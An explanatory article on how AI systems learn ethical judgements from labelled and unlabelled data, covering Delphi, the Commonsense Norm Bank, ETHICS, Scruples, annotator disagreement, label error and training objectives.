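# Supervised and unsupervised learning of ethical judgements in AI systems

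## What it means to learn ethical judgements with and without labels

A chatbot that advises someone on a quarrel with a colleague, or declines a request as harmful, applies some standard of acceptable conduct. Engineers seldom write that standard out in full as rules, and the system learns much of it from data, in one of two broad ways. In supervised learning, people label a set of cases, for instance as acceptable or wrong, and a program fits a model to those labels. In unsupervised learning, nobody supplies labels for the task, and the system has to derive its judgements from patterns in text or from a model already trained on text. Both methods depend on people, who make mistakes and disagree about right and wrong, and the choice of method affects how those mistakes and disagreements influence the system's judgements.

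### One case, several routes to a verdict

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) uses "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as an example of a statement that a language model has to mark as true or false. The statement comes from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on everyday conduct.

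A supervised learner starts from other cases, such as leaving a shift early or cancelling on a friend at the last minute, each paired with a person's verdict. If *s* is the description of a situation and *j* is the verdict on it, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible given the descriptions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, presume an objective of this kind for Delphi, a model trained on human moral judgements. Given the quitting case, the model computes a probability for each verdict and outputs the more probable one, even if no annotator has ever seen that case. The answer depends on which labelled cases it resembles, so a wrong label on a very similar case can change the answer.

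The simplest method without labels gives a claim to a language model trained only to predict text, adds the words "I think this Claim is", and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. A more complex method, Internal Coherence Maximization, labels many cases together and searches for the set of labels that best predict one another without contradiction. Other methods ignore the model's output and search its internal activations for a feature that separates acceptable cases from wrong ones.

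The main terms, applied to the quitting case:

| Term | Meaning | In the quitting case |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Fitting a model to examples that people have labelled | Annotators' verdicts on similar cases shape the answer |
| Unsupervised learning | Learning from data without labels for the task at hand | Nobody supplies a verdict on any case |
| Self-supervised learning | Unsupervised learning in which the training target comes from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence | The model learns to predict what follows "She quit without giving" |
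| Semi-supervised learning | Learning from a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled one | Verdicts on a few hundred cases, and thousands of cases with none |
| Pretraining | The first stage of training a language model, self-supervised, on a very large body of text; the result is a pretrained or base model | Stories and complaints about resignations go into the training text |
| Post-training | Later training, usually on human demonstrations or preferences, that turns a base model into an assistant | People rate possible replies to a user who wants to walk out |
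| Unsupervised elicitation | Getting a pretrained model to apply a concept it already represents, without giving it labels for that concept | A researcher obtains "True" or "False" without showing the model any human verdicts |

Elicitation assumes that models have already learned most of what they need for ethical judgement during pretraining. Evidence from 2021 seemed to contradict this. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the paper that introduced Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) found that the off-the-shelf models of the time showed poor moral judgement, including unjust biases, and concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues argue, based on newer base models, that much of the ability is present before any such teaching.

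### Three things a label could be right about

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) describes learning from data as assuming that a machine can learn how to act if it receives enough correctly labelled examples. The meaning of "correctly labelled" is clear for a photograph of a giraffe but ambiguous for a moral judgement about quitting a job without notice. That label might be correct as a record of what the annotators said, as an estimate of what a wider population would say, such as all the adults in a country, or as a judgement of whether quitting without notice really is wrong.

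A descriptive dataset records moral opinions without endorsing them. The makers of the Norm Bank, for example, released it as an account of the participants' views and said it did not set a prescriptive standard.

Generalising from the recorded judgements to a wider population requires an argument about sampling. Talat and colleagues point out that even a very good model of *p*(*j* | *s*) can at best reproduce the judgements one would get by polling the population behind the data. In Delphi's case that population was narrow. All the source datasets drew partly or wholly on Reddit, whose users skew young and male. Where the datasets gave annotators' demographics, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. People used to contracts with a month's notice may well see quitting without notice as a broken promise, while people whose jobs either side can end at any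 moment may see it as impolite. A dataset that samples only one of these groups provides little evidence of how the other would judge.

Sampling more judgements cannot reach the third target. Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, in which the mean guess was very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because a moral question has no single answer that anyone could verify empirically. Their counterexample is hostility to Roma people, which majorities in some parts of Europe share and which a model trained on crowdsourced judgements could learn.

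This objection combines two separate claims, that an ethical question has no single answer and that nobody can check the answer. Many philosophers would deny the first. The second is much harder to deny, because someone could weigh the ox but there is no comparable way to check an ethical judgement. Tolmeijer et al. note that even those who believe in objective moral values admit that working out what is permissible is a different order of problem from spotting a giraffe. By itself, the second claim rules out inferring that the average verdict is right, since without a check nobody can tell whether the crowd's errors cancel or all lean the same way.

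Talat and colleagues argue that a model which judges new cases is prescriptive, whatever its makers call it, because "you shouldn't" tells people what to do. This is convincing for Delphi, whose outputs took that form, but less so for the method itself. A system that output "most of the people polled called this wrong" would still be describing people's views.

### Error and disagreement

Suppose five people label the claim "It is wrong to quit a job without notice", and four mark it true and one false. The person who marked it false may have hit the wrong key or missed the word "without". She may also have read the claim carefully and think that employees owe their employers no warning. A slip or a misreading is a *label error*, meaning a label that, on careful review, its annotator would reject or that violates the stated labelling rule. Label errors that recur for the same kind of case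 or annotator are *systematic*, and collecting more labels from the same source will not average them out. A considered difference of opinion is *disagreement*.

Researchers have not always distinguished informative disagreement between annotators from labelling error. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), the assumption of one true label per item has long dominated machine learning, and the literature uses "disagreement" sometimes for informative differences and sometimes for noise. Plank called for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). *VariErr NLI* (2024) still found neither a theory nor a reliable procedure for telling them apart. It proposed a procedure for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which annotators explain their labels and later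 review them, and a label they no longer accept counts as an error.

Researchers who treat all disagreement among annotators as error will discard a good deal of opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from AI assistants. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from judging an action, so the figures do not carry over directly to moral labels, but they are a reason not to assume that a dissenting label is careless.

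A formula from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, shows exactly where the difficulty lies. They adapt the measurement-error model that survey researchers use, and write the label that annotator *i* gives to case *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the true label of the case. β is error due to the case itself, for example because "no notice" might mean an hour or a week. ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as a former manager's habit of siding with employers, and σ is error from fatigue or distraction on the day. Both μ and β depend on the case, so the labels alone determine only their sum, and we can't use them to distinguish an error that every annotator makes from the true label.

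Chew and colleagues also develop a version in which the true label may differ from one annotator to another. With the same data, the manager's severity, which counted as error under a shared truth, can now be part of what is true for the manager. The researchers offer a test of which version better fits a given task, which helps in deciding whether to merge the labels or keep them separate. The test cannot show whether an ethical question has a single true answer, because annotators who grew up with the same customs would produce labels that look like a single shared truth whether or not there is one.

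Calling the fifth annotator's considered verdict an error therefore assumes that the case has one correct answer, and people disagree about that. Moral realists think there is a fact about whether quitting without notice is wrong in the circumstances described, so at least one of the five annotators is mistaken, and it could be the four who agree. Relativists think a verdict is correct relative to the standards of a culture or a person, so the fifth annotator is wrong only if she has misapplied her own standards. Pluralists think several values bear on the case, such as fairness to colleagues and the freedom to leave, and that both verdicts can be reasonable if no ranking of those values holds for everyone.

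### A difference of degree

An unsupervised method uses no human verdicts on the task, but it still relies on human judgement because people wrote the pretraining text. Some of that text comes close to labelled data. Three of Delphi's source datasets draw wholly or substantially on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where users describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. A base model whose pretraining text included that forum was trained on many cases with verdicts attached, although nobody prepared them as labels.

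People also choose the cases and word the question. The Norm Bank's claim is about whether quitting without notice is *polite*. Many people who would call that rude would not call it wrong, so changing one word can change the verdict without any change in moral outlook. Talat and colleagues found the same mixing of categories in Delphi, which answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, a matter of health. Alizadeh and colleagues tested models on 8,094 statements that pair human rights with social groups. Every model failed less often when a statement said that a group *should have* a right than when it said that the group *has* it. They take this as a sign that the models have learned a human aspiration against bias. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since "poor people have the right to own property" can also be read as a description of the world, which would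 be false in some places.

Supervised methods also involve some learning without labels. Delphi was trained on labelled judgements, but it started from a pretrained language model, so unlabelled text had already shaped the representations that the labels then adjusted. Commercial chat models have been post-trained on human preferences, so asking one for a verdict draws on earlier human supervision even when the prompt contains no examples. The two kinds of method therefore differ only in whether anyone gave the system verdicts for the task in question, and how many.

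### From Jack and Jill to language models

The idea of learning ethics from cases is older than language models. Churchland (1998) sketched an account of moral knowledge and moral learning in terms of neural networks. In 1999 the philosopher Jonathan Dancy drew on such networks to respond to an objection to particularism, his view that moral questions have right answers but that no general principles yield them. Critics had asked how anybody could learn right from wrong without such principles. Dancy suggested that a neural network might generalise from old cases to new ones without any moral rule.

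Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested this suggestion on short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other, with a motive or a consequence attached. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and tested it on 38 more, and that it sorted permissible from impermissible fairly well. The choice of training cases also mattered. Unless Jack and Jill performed exactly matching actions, the network could pick up a bias for or against one sex, even if every label was as intended. Guarini concluded that classification might be possible this way, but that reclassification, which means revising earlier verdicts, was more of a problem.

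In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) analysed how a later version of the network represented cases internally. Guarini trained this version, which used 24 hidden units to represent each case, on 59 cases and tested it on 267. The labels marked killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible and letting someone die for the same reason as permissible, a contrast borrowed from the debate on abortion. The network classified one killing case as impermissible, matching its label, but its internal representation of that case was closer to the permissible cases, by a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each cluster, because the case shared most of its other features with them. The network had formed these similarities as a by-product of learning the labels, without being given information about which cases were alike.

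Work without labelled cases began at about the same time. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, proposed that a household robot should learn what is good and bad from the Japanese web. Their program counted how often a phrase occurred near positive words such as "liked" and "loved" and near negative words such as "disliked" and "hated", giving the stronger words 1.3 times the weight. It rated beer positively and warm beer negatively. They chose the emotion words themselves and assumed that the majority is right, which they admitted was "not maybe perfect". In a follow-up, Rzepka and Araki let the program rely on the average judgement only where more than two thirds of users agreed, and had it avoid acting where opinion was more evenly divided.

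Pretrained language models changed the scale of both supervised and unsupervised work and led both to use the same data. Guarini had 22 labelled cases, while Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues then drew 2,024 items from the Norm Bank and had base models label them without any human verdicts. They scored the results by how often they matched the human labels, so an unsupervised method succeeds on this measure to the extent that it reproduces the annotators' judgements.

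## How human moral labels are made and where they go wrong

Researchers use human moral labels both to train models and to test them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that existing evaluations mainly check whether a model matches human judgements on curated scenarios. Errors in the labels can therefore distort a model's judgements and also keep tests from detecting the distortion.

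Three English-language datasets show how moral labels are made. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples, most of them written by online workers. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 626,714 verdicts on 32,766 personal anecdotes from Reddit. The Commonsense Norm Bank, on which Delphi was trained, is the largest, with 1.7 million judgements. It combines five earlier datasets, including Scruples and part of ETHICS, so mistakes in either can carry over into the Norm Bank.

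### Writing the case

Hendrycks and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers had to pass a qualification test before writing cases. For the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, a worker wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, and another with nearly identical wording in which the narrator doesn't. Because the two share most of their words, a model has to find the detail that makes one of them wrong.

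In other parts of ETHICS, workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request, and named the character traits that a scenario illustrates. For the part on utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, they ranked events by how pleasant they would be for the person concerned. One ranking places learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday above learning of it on one's wedding day. A utilitarian needs such information to decide what to do, but the workers were not judging actions, so a model that reproduces their rankings has learned what people enjoy or dread.

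Short cases also leave out context. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might do it to save someone. Hendrycks and colleagues knew of such exceptions, but assumed ordinary circumstances and treated the text as containing everything relevant. The label is correct under those assumptions, but becomes misleading when someone uses a model trained on it to judge a firefighter's break-in from a description that doesn't mention the fire.

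Lourie and colleagues used posts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum described earlier, instead of invented cases. The posts are often several paragraphs long and give much more context, but only from one party. In one, the author says "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before a salesperson can speak, and a friend calls this rude. All seven recorded verdicts favour the author, though none of the people judging heard from the salesperson.

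Users of the forum sometimes edit a post after reading the comments, so a verdict can be paired with a story the commenter never saw. To prevent this, Lourie and colleagues recovered the original text from a bot that saves it, and dropped any post whose original text they could not find.

### Collecting the verdicts

After a worker wrote a case for ETHICS, other workers relabelled it. Hendrycks and colleagues kept cases on justice, duties and commonsense morality if at least four of five labellers agreed, and cases on character traits only if all three did. The longer commonsense cases came from the same Reddit forum as Scruples, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart with about 78,000 examples, also leaves out cases with split evaluations.

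These checks catch many careless mistakes, since four careful workers will usually outvote one who hits the wrong key. They also remove cases on which careful people differ. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to exclude such cases, so they also left mercy killing and capital punishment out of the commonsense cases. The remaining training data contains few examples of moral disagreement, although some cases that four in five workers agree on would still divide a larger group.

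The formula from Chew and colleagues implies that agreement cannot rule out an error that all five workers share. In the dataset's documentation, Hendrycks and colleagues answered "Unknown" to a standard question about errors and sources of noise.

Wrong labels are probably more common in one part of ETHICS, the Hard Test set. To build it, the researchers repeatedly trained two small models on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and selected the examples with the largest errors. This removes cases that a model can solve from superficial cues. It also tends to select mislabelled cases, because a model that has learned the right pattern will have a large error on a wrongly labelled example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extra round of agreement checks for the normal test set only. Some of the gap between the scores on the two sets may therefore come from wrong labels.

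The Reddit votes have a different weakness, which comes from how they were counted. Hendrycks and colleagues took each comment with a clear verdict and added its upvotes to the total for that verdict. Readers have already seen the comment's verdict when they upvote it, and may upvote it because it is funny. A single popular comment could supply all 100 votes, so the 95% threshold does not guarantee close to 95 independent judgements.

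Lourie and colleagues counted the commenters instead, including only those who replied directly to the post so that the verdicts would be more independent. They also kept the whole distribution of verdicts, so a user of Scruples can tell a unanimous case from a divided one. This leaves fewer votes. The average anecdote has about 19, but the median is eight, and with eight votes a single commenter moves the result by 12.5 percentage points.

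For a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues paid workers to pick the less ethical action in each pair. They first screened the workers with a statistical method that scores reliability by agreement with other workers. This helps exclude people who click at random, but someone with careful and unusual moral views can also score badly, so the screening may remove disagreement before labelling begins.

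### Whose verdicts

In their one check across cultures, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking workers in India relabel each short commonsense case in the test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the stored label 93.9% of the time. In the main text, they take the remaining 6.1% as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, but in the appendix they suspect that many of the mismatches come from idioms and other misunderstandings. Both explanations are plausible, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the labels alone, because a worker who misreads an idiom and a worker who holds a different norm produce the same mismatch.

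The high figure also covers only cases that had already passed an agreement check among the original workers, on topics that were meant to be uncontroversial. The Indian workers might have differed much more over the cases that this check removed.

Some labels in ETHICS record the annotator's estimate of other people's opinions rather than the annotator's own view. Workers ranked pleasantness from the perspective of a typical person from the United States, so a British worker had to guess what Americans enjoy. In the part on justice, an explanation counted as reasonable if the annotator could easily imagine an everyday person offering it. An annotator can get such labels wrong by misjudging what others think, without making a moral mistake.

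Nautilus describes the contents of the Norm Bank as the moral judgements of American people. These judgements come from a narrow pool of sources, and adding a million more from the same sources would not widen it.

### From verdict to stored label

Commenters on the Reddit forum give their verdicts as abbreviations, such as "YTA" for "you're the asshole". Lourie and colleagues used pattern-matching rules to sort these into five categories: the poster is wrong, the other party is wrong, everyone is wrong, nobody is wrong, or more information is needed. They checked a sample of 625 comments by hand and found that the rules had missed 6% of the verdicts against the other party, 14% of those that blamed nobody and 22% of the requests for more information.

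The stored distribution is therefore slightly biased towards verdicts that blame someone. The size of the bias is uncertain, because only about 2% of verdicts are requests for more information, and a sample of 625 comments would contain roughly a dozen of them. Collecting more comments would not correct the bias, because the same rules would apply to the new ones.

The categories can misrepresent what a commenter meant. Lourie and colleagues map "NTA", short for "not the asshole", to "the other party is wrong". In the closed-door case, the dataset therefore records the seven verdicts as judgements that the salesperson was wrong. This is defensible on a strict reading, because the forum has a separate abbreviation for cases where nobody is to blame. But some of the seven commenters may have meant only that the post's author was entitled to close the door.

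The makers of the Norm Bank went further and reworded the cases. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, they reduced the moral issue in each example to a simple statement and paired it with a judgement. They used templates to put judgements from different sources into a common form, so one model can train on all of them. But the people who made the original judgements never saw the new wording, so a label that accurately records their view of a story can be wrong for the statement that replaces it.

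A few words can change how a case should be judged. In examples published by Jiang and colleagues, Delphi labels ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but ignoring one from "your parents who abandoned you" as okay. If a summary of the second case dropped "who abandoned you", the stored label would be wrong even if every annotator had judged the original case well.

Some judgements in the Norm Bank are barely about morality, and Delphi's answers reflect this. It called mowing the lawn with a broken mower "bad", although most people would consider that merely unwise. If imprudence and cruelty are both labelled "bad", a model can't learn the difference between them from the label alone.

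### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

The exact question matters even when two questions should have the same answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with four invented codes for office or school clothing, school meals, pets in an apartment building and online forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, any one of which was a violation. The pet code, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

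One group of participants looked at a picture of a dog and said whether each feature was present, without being told about the code. The researchers then recorded a violation of the code if the participant had reported any of the three features. A second group read the code, said whether the dog violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. For each code, 20 people per group labelled each of 2,000 pictures or comments. The study had 3,373 participants from the United States and Canada, including a third group described below.

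Answers from the group asked only about features yielded more violations under all four codes than the other group's judgements did. If people applied the codes mechanically, the two shares would be about the same. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew they were judging a violation were also less likely to report the feature. The groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the individual meals but on only 3.5% of the comments.

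The researchers tested whether the second group's answers differed only because that group knew more about the setting, since a skirt that looks ordinary at a party may look short in an office. They asked the third group about features and described the setting, but did not present a code. The gap between these answers and the direct judgements remained. Asking whether an object complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference either.

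Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer means judging someone. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog "large" is harmless if nothing follows from it, but saying that the dog breaks a building's rules could lead to its owner losing an apartment.

The difference carries over to models trained on these labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the labels derived from features and another on the direct judgements, and tested both against direct judgements of new cases. The classifiers trained on labels derived from features were less accurate and reported more false violations under all four codes. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the training data.

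Which group gave the better labels is debatable. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct judgements as the target because such a system is meant to reproduce the decisions people would make. Someone who cares most about applying rules uniformly could reply that the second group was too lenient and that the feature labels are closer to the code as written. The researchers call it an open question whether judges should settle the facts first. Collecting 20 labels per case did not narrow the gap between the groups, so a developer still has to choose which question to ask labellers based on the intended use.

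These results come from dress codes and pet rules, so they do not show how large the gap would be for moral verdicts. The researchers also chose pictures and comments that arguably had at least one prohibited feature. A random sample would contain more easy cases and probably show a smaller gap. Moral datasets are still clearly at risk, because people who report that a remark is insulting have not said that the speaker did wrong. A template that turns the first answer into the second will tend to make a model harsher than the people who labelled its data.

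### The same person on another day

ETHICS used new workers to check each label, so it did not test whether the first worker would have given the same answer a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people to make the same moral choices repeatedly. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and daily drinks before diagnosis.

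Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. For each repeated comparison, *response stability* is the fraction of times a person chose their more frequent answer. The score is 1 if the person always gives the same answer and 0.5 if their answers split evenly.

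On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients.

To look for changed views behind these changed answers, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. It estimates how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance:

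$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gives four groups:

| Repeated answers | Estimated weights | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
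| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few features from the start, and on fewer over time |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Used many features and changed their relative importance considerably |

The third pattern looks like noise around a settled view. The narrowing in the first two has at least two possible explanations. People may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers the better labels. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed, and need to ask people for their reasons.

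Noise and changed views are even harder to separate than the table suggests. Keswani and colleagues measure the difficulty of a comparison with a standard model of choice, in which β is the weight a person gives to feature *F*:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Even if a person's moral view is completely fixed and the weights never change, this model predicts less consistent answers to difficult comparisons. If the sum is 4, the person picks patient A 98% of the time, and two answers to the same comparison will differ less than 4% of the time. If the sum is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and two answers will differ about 39% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found more instability in difficult comparisons and took this as evidence of something beyond random noise, but in this model random noise alone produces the same result.

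Noisy answers also make the estimated weights shift, because eight weights are estimated from only 60 choices per session. Some of the 153 people in the last group may therefore have held steady views but answered carelessly. The 153 people did answer faster than the 55 whose weights were steady. A person's models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is better evidence of real change, because constant noise would not produce it, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

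Whatever the cause, these people were harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each person's choices, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. In three of four tests, networks trained on a single session from the last group also became less accurate over the following questions. All this happened within two weeks, but a dataset of moral labels may stay in use for years.

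### Which faults more annotators would remove

The simplest way to make labels more reliable is to ask more people. This helps when annotators make independent mistakes, but not when they all receive the same incomplete text or the same processing step alters all their answers.

| Fault | Example | Would more annotators remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or misreading | A worker hits the wrong key | Mostly yes, if others do not make the same mistake |
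| Missing context | "I broke into a building", with no mention of a fire | No. They would read the same text, though a split vote might reveal the gap |
| Non-moral judgement stored as moral | A broken mower is "bad" | No. The question or the answer categories have to change |
| Narrow pool of annotators | Workers from three English-speaking countries | Only if the new annotators come from other groups |
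| Votes that influence one another | Readers upvote a verdict they have just read | No. People have to judge before they see other verdicts |
| Removal of divided cases | ETHICS drops a case on which five workers split three to two | No. The makers have to keep the case and record the split |
| Faulty extraction | Rules miss comments that ask for more information | No. The same rules would misread the new comments |
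| Rewording that changes the meaning | A summary omits that the parents abandoned the caller | Only if they judge the new wording |
| Question that does not fit the use | People report a "large" dog, and a program records a violation | No. The gap remained with 20 people per case |
| Random change from day to day | A tired participant picks the other patient | Yes for a group average. For one person's view, researchers have to ask that person again |
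| Genuine change of view | A participant comes to care more about waiting time | No. Researchers have to ask again later, and ask why |

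## How a model is trained on human moral judgements

Once researchers have a set of labelled cases, they train a model to predict the labels. Nothing in this training indicates whether a label is right, so the model can at best reproduce the verdicts of the people who labelled the data.

### What the training objective rewards

Written out for *N* pairs of a situation *s* and a verdict *j*, the sum that training maximises is

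$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

Let *n*<sub>s</sub> be the number of verdicts on situation *s*, and *q*(*j* | *s*) the share of them that are *j*. Collecting the terms for each situation gives

$$L = \sum_s n_s \sum_j q(j \mid s)\,\log p(j \mid s) = -\sum_s n_s \left[\, H(q_s) + D(q_s \,\|\, p_s) \,\right]$$

Here *H* = −Σ *q* log *q* measures how divided the annotators were, and *D* = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' shares. Training can't change *H*, which depends only on the labels. *D* is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The total is therefore highest when the model gives each verdict a probability equal to the share of annotators who chose it.

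Of the five people who judged the claim "It is wrong to quit a job without notice", four marked it true. If the model gives "true" the probability *p*, this case contributes 4 log *p* + log(1 − *p*) to the training objective. This expression peaks at −2.50 when *p* = 0.8, and falls to −4.65 for a model that is 99% sure of "true". The optimum is the same whether the fifth person hit the wrong key or had a considered objection, because both count as one vote for "false". If the dataset stores only the majority label, the optimum becomes *p* = 1 and no longer reflects the dissent.

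The derivation assumes that the model can fit every situation separately. When a description occurs only once in the data, fitting it perfectly means memorising one person's answer. Researchers usually prevent this by testing the model on held-out cases during training and stopping when its performance on them no longer improves. With unlimited data from the same source, the optimal predictions would match the distribution of verdicts in the population that supplied the labels, including any consistent errors.

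### Training Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give many training details that Talat and colleagues lacked when they wrote their critique in 2021. Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Further training on common-sense questions had turned T5 into UNICORN, which Jiang and colleagues then trained on the Norm Bank. They chose UNICORN because moral judgement often requires knowledge of how the world works. For example, to judge whether one may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, a model has to know that the child could get a shock.

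Delphi takes a short text and returns a category and a phrase. In yes/no mode, the input is a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi marks it as one that society would accept or reject and adds a phrase such as "no, women can". In free-form mode, the input is an action or a question about one. Delphi classes it as positive, negative or discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person, and adds a phrase such as "it is irresponsible". Because the verdict is a string of words, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the words, each given the situation and the words before it:

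$$\log p(j \mid s) = \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, s)$$

The Norm Bank supplied about 478,000 examples for yes/no mode and 1.2 million for free-form mode. Many of these are variations on the same human judgement. A program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new statement as one Delphi should reject. Other automated edits rephrased actions as questions or added background to them. The 1.7 million examples therefore contain fewer separate human verdicts, and a mistaken verdict that appears in several wordings counts several times in the training objective. About nine in ten examples come from Social Chemistry, a collection of crowdsourced rules of thumb, so Delphi mostly learned to reproduce the judgements of that dataset's annotators.

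Training ran for 400,000 updates of 16 examples each. This amounts to about four passes through the data, which took roughly 72 hours.

### Accuracy and its baselines

Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with general-purpose models from OpenAI on held-out examples from the Norm Bank:

| Model | Labelled examples it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | Some, in the prompt | 82.8% |
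| GPT-3.5 | None | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | None | 79.5% |
| Delphi | The full training set | 92.8% |

Delphi's 92.8% score comes from a sample of 1,000 examples. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, and the majority decided. This is more lenient than asking people for their own verdict and comparing it with Delphi's. Someone who would call an act rude may still accept "it's okay" as a plausible answer, so when people disagree about an act, either answer could pass.

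The table only weakly supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models need explicit moral teaching. GPT-3 gained more than 22 percentage points when its prompt included examples, but there were far too few examples to teach it morality from scratch. Much of its initial error probably came from the unfamiliar task and Norm Bank conventions, such as calling a broken mower "bad". GPT-4 received no examples, so some of its 13-point gap may have the same cause. These models are also several years old, and Alizadeh and colleagues' findings on newer base models suggest the opposite conclusion.

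Delphi's learning curve similarly suggests that UNICORN already contained most of what the task needed. Delphi reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with the full set of over a million.

A better test of what the Norm Bank contributed is to compare Delphi with UNICORN and T5, which were not trained on it. Jiang and colleagues trained all three on a small number of labelled examples of hate speech, and Delphi beat the better of the other two by 4.05% and 5.81% on two benchmarks. Delphi also did better on each part of ETHICS after 100 training examples per part, although the short commonsense cases from ETHICS were already in Delphi's training data. Training on moral labels therefore seems to help a model with related tasks.

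### Situations that Delphi had not seen

To test generalisation, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple actions. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its accuracy on this set was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's. When a detail was added, Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as the participants' judgements, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

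The kind of training case matters. A version of Delphi trained on a mixture that included detailed cases, such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7%, while a version trained only on simple cases, such as "speaking", reached 87.1% despite having seven times as much data.

The public found weaknesses in Delphi that the held-out examples had not revealed. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that after the release in October 2021, visitors to the website easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and gave a negative judgement only at $15 billion. Carnegie Council suggests that poorer families may see this as a bias towards the rich. Delphi may equally have learned that buying presents is fine and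 given little weight to the amount, since annotators would rarely have judged such large purchases.

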